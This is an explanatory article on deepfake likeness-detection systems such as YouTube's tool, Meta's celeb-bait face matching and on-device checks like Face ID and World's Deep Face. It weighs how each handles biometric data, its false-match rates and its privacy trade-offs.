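# Deepfake defences that collect faces and voices: risks and alternative designs

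## What likeness protection does and why it asks for a face or voice

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which AI makes a real person appear to do or say something they never did or said. Some large platforms now help people find deepfakes of themselves through likeness detection. Software searches uploaded media for a person's face or voice, and that person reviews the results and can ask the platform to take a video down. The person must first give a company a good copy of their face or voice so that the software has something to compare uploads with.

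Suppose the owner of a cooking channel learns from a viewer that a video shows her recommending diet pills she has never heard of, and she wants to know how many more there are. Before YouTube will search for them, she must supply a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. Politicians and journalists must provide the same, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Giving a service the reference face, voice or identity document it needs to search for you is called enrolment. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) quotes one creator who was "100% on board, up until the ID upload".

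### Three questions about one video

Three questions about the diet-pill video matter to her: whether it is synthetic, whom it shows, and whether that person agreed to it. People often group these together as "deepfake detection", but they need different tools, and only identifying the person shown requires a reference face or voice.

*TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes two tools that TikTok launched at about the same time. One lets politicians and government officials look for unauthorised AI-generated media of themselves, once an outside company has verified their identity. The other lets anyone upload a file and learn whether it came from an app made by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It scans for invisible watermarks and metadata that ByteDance's apps embed. It needs no selfie, because these marks don't depend on who appears in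 the clip. However, it can't identify media made with other companies' software, and it checks only files that the user has already found.

Likeness detection has the opposite limitation, because a match is evidence that a face appears in a video but not that the video is fake. YouTube warns enrolled people that their results may include genuine footage, such as clips from their own videos that other channels have uploaded. For now, a person usually has to watch the video to decide whether it is fake.

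A video file doesn't show whether the person in it consented. An actor who licensed her face to an advertiser and an actor whose face the advertiser took without permission could appear in identical videos, and the only difference would be a contract. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) lists separate grounds on which uploaders can contest a blocked video on YouTube: the person gave explicit consent, nothing in the video is altered or AI-made, the person doesn't appear in it, or the video is parody, satire or in the public interest. An uploader who relies on the last ground can admit that the video is a fake of a real person who never agreed, and still argue that it should stay up.

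The service uses the reference face only for recognition. The identity document plays no part in the search. It verifies who is enrolling, a step that YouTube says helps prevent "fraudulent and abusive uses" of the tool. Without this check, a stalker could enrol a victim's face and be notified whenever she appeared in a new video. Services collect passports and driving licences to stop people using likeness detection to track others in this way. Preventing misuse may therefore require an operator to collect more personal data.

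### How a face becomes a list of numbers

*Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), breaks the process into stages. A camera or microphone captures a sample, or the operator takes one from an existing photograph or recording. An algorithm extracts features from the sample, usually as a string of numbers. When the operator stores those numbers for later reference, they become a template, which engineers also call an embedding. A template made from a voice is a voiceprint. Later the system extracts features from new material, which the guidance calls a probe, and measures how similar they are to the template.

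Training, rather than a person, determines what the numbers mean. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains, developers train a neural network on a very large collection of faces. Training adjusts the network to raise the similarity score for two pictures of the same person and lower it for pictures of two different people. After enough training, the network can assign useful numbers to faces that were not in the collection, so a service can enrol a new person without training a new model.

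A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. Real templates run to hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. Say the enrolled template is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two uploaded videos contain faces whose features are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the division changes nothing:

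- First video: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0) = 0.96
- Second video: (0.6 × 0) + (0.8 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.48

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The operator has to choose a threshold, the minimum score that the system reports as a match. With a threshold of 0.7, the system sends only the first video to the enrolled person for review.

The choice of threshold affects which errors a system makes. The Federation of American Scientists recounts a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran members of the US Congress through Amazon's face recognition software at its default confidence threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police work called for a threshold of 99%. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.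 Two recordings of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, so, as the ICO puts it, a system can "never be certain about an individual's identity".

The comparison is the same whether the uploaded face is real or fake. A convincing fake resembles its victim, so its features are close to the victim's template, and a model built to recognise people will match it to the victim. A clumsy fake may score below the threshold, but it is also likely to fool fewer viewers.

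Voices work the same way, but the services added them later. In October 2026, Stout reported in *Made on YouTube 2026* that YouTube planned to add speaking voices later that year to make its matches more accurate. On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the company was starting to roll out an opt-in search for AI imitations of artists' singing voices. A voice reference doesn't necessarily require a new recording, because YouTube asks enrolling creators to let it process the audio already in their videos, though it says it may request a voice sample later.

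### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

One-to-one matching checks whether a sample belongs to one claimed person. The ICO gives the example of a car rental company that compares a customer's photo with the picture on a driving licence. One-to-many matching compares a sample with every enrolled person to identify whose it is. Likeness detection is one-to-many because it compares each face in each new upload with all the enrolled templates.

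Most of those faces belong to people who never signed up. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a paper on face identification, calls this a central problem of one-to-many search, because some enrolled person will always be the closest match, even when the person being scanned isn't enrolled. The usual remedy is again a threshold, but the system must still scan a face to determine that it belongs to someone who isn't enrolled. YouTube acknowledges that it scans everyone who appears in a new video, including children, and says it discards the data immediately when there is no match.

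The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly identifies as matches. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better when a service uses biometrics to log people in. That rate is respectable for one-to-one matching, but one-to-many matching produces more errors because it makes more comparisons. If a system compared one stranger's face with a million enrolled people at that rate, it would produce about 100 false matches. Even at 1 in a million, it would produce an average of one false match for each stranger in each video.

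Operators of large searches therefore need far stricter thresholds, and the best software can meet them on good photographs. In a NIST test that the Federation of American Scientists describes, the best system searched 1.6 million mugshots. It missed about one true match in 2,000 and returned a wrong person in about one search in 300, or roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons.

Mugshots are relatively easy to match, though. When the same organisation tested a leading system, the miss rate was about one in 500 for visa photos and about one in 30 for pictures from a kiosk camera. People in uploaded videos turn away, wear sunglasses and stand in bad light, so a platform should expect lower accuracy than with mugshots. Error rates also differ between groups of people. For the top system in March 2025, NIST measured false match rates of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men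 aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Estimates for groups that narrow are noisy, and the chief scientist of one face recognition company said in comments for the report that the gap between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. Even that gap would mean that some enrolled people get noticeably more strangers in their results than others do.

A larger collection can also make a false match harder for people to spot. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for a person whose own pictures they had excluded, then put the closest face from each search in a photo lineup. With larger collections, participants playing the witness were more likely to pick the innocent lookalike, and more confident when they did.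 The experiment concerned police work, and an enrolled person knows her own face far better than a witness knows a stranger's. But YouTube staff who judge a removal request may see a screenshot from her selfie video beside the disputed clip, and telling lookalikes apart is harder for them. A mistake here does much less harm than a wrongful arrest, but Rijo notes that a likeness claim has been able to block a video completely since August 2026.

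### Four things a service may hold

A likeness service accumulates four separate kinds of data that the label "biometric data" lumps together. A thief, a curious employee or a new owner of the company could do something different with each.

The source recording is the original selfie video, photograph or voice sample. It has the most uses of the four. Anyone can view or play it, any recognition model can turn it into a template, and it can be used to make another fake. A service could delete it after computing the template, but would have to ask everyone for a new one if it switched to a better model.

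A template has narrower uses, because its numbers generally work only with the model that produced them or a compatible one. But someone with such a model can use the template to find the person it was made from in any collection of photos or videos. Researchers have also shown that a recognisable face can sometimes be rebuilt from a template (template inversion).

The identity document carries a legal name, a date of birth and a document number, which someone could use for ordinary identity fraud without any face recognition. The log of matches is easy to overlook because the service creates it rather than collecting it from the user. It records where a person's face has appeared, in both fakes and genuine footage. For someone whom strangers have put into sexual deepfakes, the log is in effect a list of where to find the material she most wants removed.

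YouTube keeps the face video, the full legal name and the template under one identifier, and stores information from the identity document separately, in the person's payments profile. A channel's managers and editors can review the matches, and when several people have enrolled through one channel, each person's legal name appears next to the videos that show that person.

### Why nobody can reissue a face

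The cook in the example can't replace her face as she could a passport or a leaked password. A new password makes the stolen one useless, but a recording of her face that leaks this year will still resemble her for many years. Some schemes transform a template so that an operator can cancel it and issue a different one from the same face, but NIST describes their availability as limited, and cancelling a template does nothing about a leaked source recording.

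The same guidelines, however, state that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face in the street, and the cook has already published hundreds of hours of video showing hers. How much a selfie video adds depends on who is enrolling. For a popular creator, the new exposure may be mostly the verified name and document attached to the face, while for a private person with few pictures online, the recording itself may be the larger part.

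Five designs address this problem. In the first, people enrol with the platform and trust it with their data. In the second, they keep their templates on their own phone or computer, which does the matching. In the third, a server holds templates in a form its operator cannot read. In the fourth, a service matches files that victims have reported, without recognising anyone. In the fifth, publishers attach proof to genuine recordings, so that nobody has to search for fakes. Supporters of these designs disagree about what a breach would expose, whether the data or the system will be used for other purposes, whether companies will train AI models on what they collect, and what courts and regulators count as collecting a biometric.

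## The case for enrolling people with the platform

The platforms' first argument for enrolment is their access to uploads. Only YouTube receives every YouTube upload, while the cook sees only the videos she comes across or her viewers send her. If she watched one-minute clips for eight hours a day, she would see 480 a day and could still miss a fake on a channel with forty subscribers. An outside company can search public pages for her, but it has to find and download each video before checking it, and the host can limit how much it downloads. YouTube already runs automated checks for copyright and advertising suitability, so it can add a face comparison to them.

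YouTube compares the tool to Content ID, its copyright system. A record label gives YouTube a reference copy of a song, and YouTube searches uploads for it. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) explains that Content ID helps YouTube comply with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. There is no equivalent federal law for likeness. YouTube has endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create one. Meanwhile, it removes fakes under its own privacy rules. People can complain under those rules without enrolling, but only about videos they have already found.

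Talent agencies have a further reason to want the tool, because some of their clients have no YouTube channel. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) has worked on it with YouTube since December 2024. YouTube has since opened it to agencies, management companies and the celebrities they represent, whether or not the celebrity has a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Agency staff can review the matches, which a busy actor is unlikely to do.

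Enrolment also lets the platform check who is asking. Besides stalkers, YouTube has to worry about impostors who would use the tool to silence people. Someone who enrolled as a politician could file complaints in that politician's name against critical videos. Such complaints do more damage now that a likeness claim can block a video completely.

These arguments make a strong case that the host has to do the scanning, because it has the videos. They are weaker on who should hold the data, since they don't show that the host needs a template it can read or must keep identity details once it has checked them. Enrolling with YouTube also finds nothing on TikTok, so someone who wants the same search everywhere has to give the same face data to each company.

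### How YouTube's system works

The cook starts in YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels. She must be over 18 and an owner or manager of the channel. She agrees to "YouTube using biometric technology to search for your likeness on YouTube", then uses her phone to photograph her identity document and record the selfie video. YouTube says verification can take up to five days. It fails if the name on the document doesn't match her Google payments profile, which causes trouble for teams that share one account.

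YouTube builds her template from the selfie video and from images of her face in her uploads. The uploads should make the template more reliable, because they show her from many angles over several years rather than with one hairstyle in one light. They also mean that she hands over more material than the half-minute or so she records on her phone.

The system then searches each newly uploaded video once. Rijo notes that it doesn't scan older videos. This is a serious gap for the cook, who enrolled to find out how many diet-pill videos were already online. Content ID does check earlier uploads when a copyright owner adds a new work, which YouTube's *What is a claim?* calls a "legacy scan". A legacy scan for faces would help her, but it would also scan many more people who never enrolled.

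Possible matches go into a review queue, which she can filter by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. For each one she can:

- ask for removal under the privacy rules, if her face looks altered or AI-made
- ask for removal under copyright law, if the video reuses her own footage
- archive the match, which leaves the video up

If she asks for removal on privacy grounds, YouTube fills in the form with her verified legal name, and its staff decide whether to grant the request. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that "detection does not guarantee removal" and says the company preserves parody and satire, including when they target world leaders. A sketch that puts a minister's face on a puppet would probably stay up under this policy, which does not protect the diet-pill advertisement.

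A match can also lead to a likeness claim, which the uploader can dispute. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that the uploader will see who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. These can be different people, since an agent may file for an actor. A claim brings no strike against the channel. After a false match, an uploader would use one of the four grounds for dispute, that the person doesn't appear in the video. YouTube did not disclose how many disputes succeed, so outsiders can't use disputes to estimate how often the system gets the wrong person.

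YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in. Each sign-in restarts that period, so if someone signs in every week, the company can keep their selfie video for decades.

She can also withdraw at any time. YouTube then deletes all three items, though it may take up to 24 hours to stop finding matches. She has to delete the identity details in her payments profile separately. She loses the list of detected videos when she turns the feature off. YouTube asks for separate, optional consent before using templates to improve its detection models.

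### From invited stars to every adult

YouTube named its first creator testers in April 2025, including MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee. The general rollout began on 21 October 2025 with members of the Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. According to MacRumors (2025), YouTube started with those who "may have the most immediate use for the tool" and planned to reach all monetised creators by January 2026. It extended access to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, and to agencies and their clients in April.

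In May YouTube opened its deepfake detection tool to all creators aged 18 and over. Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, anybody could use it in practice. People still had to enrol from a computer. The tool could not find a fake from the voice alone, although the removal form asked whether the video copied the person's voice. On 8 December, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* (Bell, 2026) reported that people could enrol through the mobile app.

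Ordinary professionals have good reason to want the tool, and opening it to all adults answered a fair complaint that famous people were getting protection first. The same month, the American Medical Association published a framework against deepfake "doctors" who endorse unproven treatments, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. A local doctor has no agent to look for such videos, but also has far fewer public recordings than MrBeast, so enrolling gives away more relative to what is already public.

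As of June 2026, YouTube's help page still described a search for faces only, and some accounts of the tool repeat that limit. The company announced its speaking-voice search in September. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes it as an additional layer of the existing search. The newer tool for artists' singing searches for the voice itself, which suits fake songs because they may show no face. When it finds a match, the artist can request removal or leave the song up.

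### How many false alerts to expect

YouTube has not published a false match rate or a miss rate for likeness detection. It calls the feature experimental and says it is still tuning the software. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (April 2026) judged that, until the company shares more about accuracy, false positives and removals, the tool is more useful as an alert system than as a complete answer.

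Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the accuracy that such a wide search needs. Suppose that 1 million people have enrolled, that the platform scans 10 million faces a day, and that the false match rate is 1 in 100 million. These are round numbers for illustration, not YouTube's. The system compares every face with every template:

- Comparisons: 10 million × 1 million = 10 trillion a day
- False alerts: 10 trillion ÷ 100 million = 100,000 a day

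The result depends heavily on the false match rate. The table keeps the same million people and 10 million faces, and adds two rates from NIST. One is the rate NIST requires for logging in, and the other is roughly the rate the best system achieved on mugshots.

| False match rate | False alerts a day | Average for each enrolled person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (logging in) | 1 billion | 1,000 a day |
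| 1 in 100 million | 100,000 | one every 10 days |
| 1 in 500 million (mugshots) | 20,000 | one every 50 days |

At the middle rate, the cook would get about 36 false alerts a year. Opening the tool to every adult wouldn't in itself increase that number, because the platform would compare her template with the same 10 million faces a day however many other people enrolled.

For uploaders, however, each new template adds one more person the system can confuse them with. About one uploaded face in 100 sets off a false alert when a million people are enrolled, and about one in ten when 10 million are. Most of these alerts would not harm the uploader, because the enrolled person would look at the video, see a stranger and archive it. The uploader is harmed when someone files a claim without looking carefully.

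Whether 36 false alerts a year are tolerable depends on how many actual deepfakes the tool also finds. A film star who appears in fifty deepfakes a week would hardly notice the false alerts. A private person who appears in one a year would have to reject about 36 strangers to find it, and might well have stopped checking by then. YouTube has just opened the tool to millions of people who, like this private person, rarely appear in deepfakes.

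The number of false alerts also varies widely around the average, because false matches fall mostly on people who have lookalikes. Someone whose double posts a video every day might get a false alert every day, while most people get almost none. And the calculation leaves out genuine footage of the enrolled person, which is a correct match but still takes time to review.

Adding voice could cut the number of false alerts. Suppose the platform required both the face and the voice to match, and the voice check wrongly accepted one stranger in 100. If face errors and voice errors were independent, the 100,000 false alerts would fall to 1,000. But the system would miss any fake that pairs the cook's face with somebody else's voice, or with music. If YouTube uses voice only to rank matches, it will miss fewer fakes but also remove fewer false alerts.

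### What "very small" can show

The best-known evidence about results is a March 2026 statement by Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, which techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* reproduces. Hanif said that creators may see "lots of matches", but that most turn out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business" and the amount of content they ask YouTube to remove is "actually very small".

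Some later reports changed the meaning of Hanif's remark. eWeek, for example, describes the very small number as "actual removals", but Hanif was talking about requests. Before YouTube removes a video, its system has to find it, the enrolled person has to review it and ask for removal, and staff have to agree. A low number of requests doesn't show how often staff agree. Hanif also didn't give a figure in these remarks or say how many people had enrolled.

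If Hanif's account is right, few of the matches that creators saw in the tool's first year bothered them enough to complain. This suggests that many AI videos of popular creators are fan tributes and jokes, and it weakens the worry that people would use the tool to remove every video they dislike.

Hanif's remark is not evidence that harmful fakes are rare, because a fake that the system misses never reaches the queue. YouTube tells people that an empty list means only that it has not detected unauthorised use. Creators may also have left their queues unread, or used the copyright process instead when a fake reused their footage. They also depend on publicity and may gain followers from a silly AI clip, whereas a teacher whose face appears in a sexual deepfake gains nothing. Hanif made the remark before YouTube opened the tool to all adults and introduced likeness claims, so it is a poor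 guide to how people use the tool now.

Revenue sharing may also affect the number of removal requests. Axios reported in March that YouTube was considering letting people earn revenue from videos that use their likeness, as copyright owners can through Content ID. The likeness claims that Rijo described in August offered no share of revenue. If YouTube adds a share, creators will have a reason to leave fakes up, and removal requests could fall further without any improvement in detection.

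A small number of removals could still justify the tool, because it could find a sexual deepfake that the victim would never have come across and so could not have reported through the ordinary complaints form. But YouTube collects a face and an identity document from everyone who enrols, including the many who will never need a removal. To judge whether the benefit justifies collecting this data, outsiders would need to know how many harmful videos the tool found that people had not already found themselves, and YouTube has not released that number.

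### Meta's search of suspected scam ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, compares far fewer faces. Its target is "celeb-bait", ads that use a famous person's image to draw people into a scam. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024), automated classifiers review every ad. If an ad looks like a scam and shows a public figure at risk of being used in celeb-bait, the system compares the face in the ad with that person's profile pictures. Meta blocks the ad if the faces match and it determines that the ad is a scam. It needs the face comparison because scammers imitate legitimate ads that feature celebrities.

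Meta says in *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* that it makes its reference embeddings from profile photos and other photos the person has already uploaded. It recommends having at least one that shows nobody else. The person doesn't have to record a new selfie video, but Meta asked for less consent than YouTube, which searches only for people who have opted in. Biometric Update reported that Meta's first trial, in October 2024, covered 50,000 public figures, whom Meta would notify and allow to opt out.

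Meta promises to delete facial data from an ad immediately after the comparison, whether or not it finds a match. The promise doesn't cover the embeddings made from the public figure's own photos, which Meta needs for the next comparison.

Checking faces only in suspicious ads greatly reduces the number of false matches. Suppose the classifiers pass on 10,000 faces a day and the system compares each with 500,000 public figures, at the same false match rate of 1 in 100 million. That makes 5 billion comparisons and about 50 false matches a day, compared with 100,000 in the earlier example. Many of those 50 would do no harm, because the ads would be scams that deserve blocking anyway. But if the classifiers miss a scam, the system never checks the faces in it.

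Meta later extended the matching to the UK and the EU, and then to accounts that impersonate public figures, according to Social Media Today. Briefly's *Meta Expands Use of Facial ID to Combat 'Celeb-Bait' Scams* quotes Meta as saying it protects nearly 500,000 public figures, and that face recognition "more than doubled" the volume of celebrity scam ads it could detect and remove in testing. This is better evidence than YouTube's because it compares results with and without the technology. But Meta's figure is a ratio without totals, and a doubling could mean catching 20% of such ads instead of 10%, or 90% instead of 45%.

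On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect users from scam ads. Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) reports that the Commission's examples included ads that used AI-generated or edited material to make well-known people appear to have grown rich from an investment. Meta can still reply. The finding covers its whole handling of scam ads, so it isn't a test of face matching, but it does show that a company can double its detections and still have a large problem with scam ads.

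According to Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the Commission also called for easier reporting and better verification of advertisers. Neither requires a victim's face. With advertiser verification, the people who pay for ads have to prove who they are, rather than the people who appear in them. YouTube could not apply this as easily to ordinary uploads, because most uploaders are not paying customers.

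### Monitoring firms and models of mannerisms

No platform searches its rivals' sites, so some people pay an outside firm, such as the US companies Loti and Vermillio, to search many sites at once. The client supplies reference images, and a voice sample if the service covers voices. The firm then looks for matches on public pages and helps get fakes taken down. An actor whose fakes appear on a dozen sites can enrol once with the firm instead of separately with each site.

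However, the firm lacks the host's main advantage. It sees a video only after publication, and it can't search private groups or sites that block its software. It also holds a copy of the client's face, which is a second copy if the client also uses YouTube's tool. Continuous monitoring requires the firm to keep a template for as long as the client subscribes, and what happens to the template after that depends on the firm's terms.

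Forensic researchers have tried a different kind of reference, a model of how a person moves when speaking. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), by Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues, describes such models for individual politicians. Software tracked 20 features of the face and head, such as a raised eyebrow or a tilt of the head. For each ten-second clip, the researchers calculated how closely every pair of features moved together, which gave 190 numbers (20 × 19 ÷ 2). They trained a separate model on genuine footage of each politician to flag clips that showed the politician's face without their usual patterns of movement.

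This method addresses whether the video is fake, a question that likeness detection leaves to the enrolled person. It needs no selfie or identity document, because the researchers worked from public footage. But it needs hours of that footage, and the politicians didn't have to consent. A model of someone's mannerisms is also a biometric reference, and anyone who has it can keep it indefinitely.

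The method suited the fakes of its time, which often used software to put the target's face on an impersonator but kept the impersonator's movements. Newer generators can learn from footage of the person they imitate, so they may also reproduce that person's mannerisms. People also move differently in different settings, so a model trained on formal speeches to camera can misclassify a relaxed interview. The cook has enough footage on her channel to train such a model, but most of the adults who can now enrol with YouTube don't have that much.

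## The case for matching on the person's own device

Supporters of on-device matching want deepfake protection to work like face unlock on a phone, which already does much of what a likeness service does. The phone records its owner's face, makes a template and compares new images with that template, but the phone's maker never receives any of this data.

The main argument for matching on the person's own device is that it limits what a thief can steal at once. A single break-in at a platform that stores selfie videos, names and templates could expose everyone who had enrolled. To steal templates kept on a million phones, a thief would have to break into each phone. A company that never had the templates also can't sell them, pass them to a new owner or hand them over in response to a subpoena. The cook would not have to rely on YouTube to delete her selfie video, because YouTube would not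 have one. The law may also treat such a company differently. Where templates are stored matters under European guidance, and *G.T. v. Samsung* raised the question of whether a phone maker has collected templates that stay on its customers' phones.

### How a phone recognises its owner

Apple (2026) explains in its platform security guide how Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones and some iPads, works:

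1. The camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to make a depth map, along with a flat infrared image. It varies the sequence of captures at random, signs them digitally and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a processor that the phone isolates from its main one.
2. A neural network in protected hardware turns the captures into a template. At enrolment it uses a variety of poses. The Secure Enclave then discards the images.
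3. The Secure Enclave encrypts the template and stores it. The encryption depends on a number built into each chip during manufacturing, which Apple and its suppliers can't read, so the stored data is useless on another device.
4. When someone looks at the phone, the same hardware makes a new list of numbers and compares it with the stored template.
5. The phone unlocks or stays locked. If an app asked for the check, it learns only whether the check succeeded.

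Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with their face at less than 1 in 1 million. The chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. A rate of 1 in a million is ample for this kind of one-to-one matching.

Face ID also updates its template as the owner's appearance changes. If it narrowly fails to recognise someone who then enters the passcode, it takes another capture and adds it to the enrolled data, which helps it recognise an owner who has grown a beard.

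A likeness app can't use this template. Apple doesn't give apps access to it, and Face ID builds it partly from depth maps, which an ordinary video doesn't contain. The app would have to make its own template from ordinary photos. It could encrypt that template with a key that the phone releases only after a Face ID match. But the Secure Enclave runs only software that Apple has signed, so the app would have to decrypt the template and compare it on the main processor. The data would still stay on the phone, but with weaker protection against malicious software.

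### Live calls, locked accounts and single clips

On-device matching works best when there is one claimed person and little material to check, as in a video call. The Next Web (2026) reports that the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in early 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong authorised transfers during a call in which every other participant was a deepfake. The employee needed only a way to tell whether the people on the screen were really there, which didn't require a search of the internet.

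World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sells such a check under the name Deep Face. The user first visits an Orb, a device that photographs the face and irises and sends signed copies of the images to the user's phone. According to Zoom (2026), when the user joins a meeting, an app on the phone compares the Orb's photo, a new selfie and a frame from the meeting's video. If all three match, a badge appears on the user's video. The check became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers in October 2026, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026).

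The selfie is essential because a good deepfake of a finance director would match the director's Orb photo. An impostor would also need the director's phone and would have to get past its live selfie check. The director's phone does the matching and colleagues see only the badge, so they don't need a reference image of the director.

However, Torpey reports that one check keeps the badge active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. With an extension, a badge on Friday may mean only that the account's owner passed a check on Monday. Zoom also lets a host require checks in a waiting room or request one during the call, which would make more sense before a transfer of $25 million. The system analyses video but not audio, as SecurityBrief notes, so it doesn't protect against a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call.

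Zoom says that the confirmation "happens on device" and that it receives no personal data from the check. This describes only the comparison. According to Zoom's *Handling media data*, Zoom's servers send live video over a network connection to the outside company's application. That documentation doesn't cover how World then gets the frame to the user's phone. Not every image stays on the phone, then, though the extra exposure is probably small because an ordinary Zoom call passes through Zoom's servers anyway.

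World's developer, Tools for Humanity, also keeps some data. In its privacy policy, the company says that Deep Face processes all biometric data on the device and that it retains "only anonymized data" (Tools for Humanity, 2026). Separately, the company collects details about the phone, including its IP address, installed apps and battery level. Users can choose to donate their Orb images and selfies to train its models. To stop anyone registering twice, World splits a code made from each person's irises into encrypted pieces and distributes them among servers run by different organisations. This part of World uses the third design, in which servers hold templates that their operators can't read.

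The Orb images pass through a server on their way to the phone. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024), published under the project's former name, describes temporary storage that holds the encrypted images but can't decrypt them. The phone generates the keys. According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025), the Orb then deletes its copy and the company keeps none.

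Keeping the images on phones has not settled World's disputes with regulators. Torpey lists several orders against the project, including one from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, who called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Courts and regulators in Kenya and the Philippines objected that World had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. Storing the images locally doesn't resolve either objection, because both are about how and why World collects them.

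Cloned voices need a different kind of check. Suppose a man's phone stored his mother's voiceprint and compared it with the voice of any caller claiming to be her. A good clone would match, and each relative who wanted the same protection would need another copy of her voiceprint. The phone could instead look for traces of artificial speech, which doesn't require her voiceprint. If the analysis ran entirely on the phone, the call audio would not have to leave it.

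A phone app can still send video frames to a server for analysis. Trend Micro offers a mobile feature that checks live video calls for AI-generated media, and it describes the techniques and setup but not where the analysis runs. A buyer who wants the analysis to stay on the phone needs a clear statement from the maker, and preferably a test of what the app transmits.

One-to-one matching also suits account recovery. If the cook forgets her password, her phone can check her face and send the service a signed confirmation, so the service never receives her face data. But people often need to recover an account because they have lost their phone, and then the service must rely on a second device, a printed code or an identity document.

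Checking one suspicious clip is easier still. The phone downloads the clip, computes features for the faces in it and compares them with the template. The cook could watch a short clip herself, but the software would save her time with a three-hour livestream or a hundred links from viewers.

### How much a phone would have to download

Finding unknown fakes is much harder because the template and the uploads have to be in the same place. Either the phone receives the uploads, or the platform receives the template, which brings back the enrolment this design is supposed to avoid.

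YouTube said in April 2025 that people were uploading more than 20 million videos a day. Suppose the average video lasts two minutes and a small version takes up 10 megabytes. The cook's phone would have to download 200 terabytes to search one day's uploads. That would take about six months over a connection of 100 megabits a second.

The platform could reduce what it sends to one still picture for every ten seconds of video, which would be enough to find most faces that stay on screen. Or it could compute each face's features itself and send only the resulting numbers. The table assumes 20 kilobytes per still, one face per video and 1 kilobyte for each face's numbers.

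| What the phone receives | Data for one day's uploads | Download time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of every video | 200 terabytes | 185 days |
| One still for every 10 seconds | 4.8 terabytes | 4.4 days |
| Numbers for every face | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes |

The phone could not keep up with the stills even if it had a faster connection. Suppose it needs a hundredth of a second to find and process the faces in each one, draws 2 watts while it works, and has a battery that holds 15 watt-hours:

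- Stills: 20 million videos × 12 = 240 million a day
- Processing time: 240 million × 0.01 seconds = 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days
- Energy: 2.4 million seconds × 2 watts = about 1,330 watt-hours, or 89 full charges

These assumptions are rough, but even a phone ten times as efficient would need almost three days and nine battery charges to search one day of YouTube uploads.

The design in the last row of the table seems technically practical, but it would expose people who never enrolled. A recent phone could compare 20 million short lists of numbers with one template in seconds, and many home connections could handle 20 gigabytes a day. However, those lists are face data about everyone who appears in the platform's videos, including children, and the platform would be sending them to every enrolled person. Anyone who extracted the lists from their own phone could use them to look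 for somebody else, such as a former partner in hiding.

Moving the search to a phone doesn't make it more accurate. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, roughly Face ID's limit, checking 20 million faces a day would produce about 20 false alerts.

### Letting someone else narrow the search

The phone would have far less to process if something else first picked out the videos worth checking. Say a search for the cook's name turns up 200 new videos a day. Her phone would need 2,400 stills, or 48 megabytes, and could process them in 24 seconds. Friends and viewers could also send links to the phone. The search engine's operator could see that somebody was looking for the cook, but would not need her template.

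This would find videos that mention her. It could easily miss the diet-pill advertisement, which may show her face to win viewers' trust without naming her. It would be even less useful to a private person whose name few uploaders know.

A platform could narrow the search without relying on names. Meta already uses classifiers to pick out ads that look like scams before it compares any faces. If it sent each phone stills from 10,000 of these ads a day, each ad as long as the videos in the earlier example, the download would be 2.4 gigabytes. A phone could download the stills over home Wi-Fi at night and process them in 20 minutes, using less than 5% of its battery. The ads are public, so sending them to phones would reveal much less than sending lists of face data. However, a scam might run for most of a day before the phone checked it.

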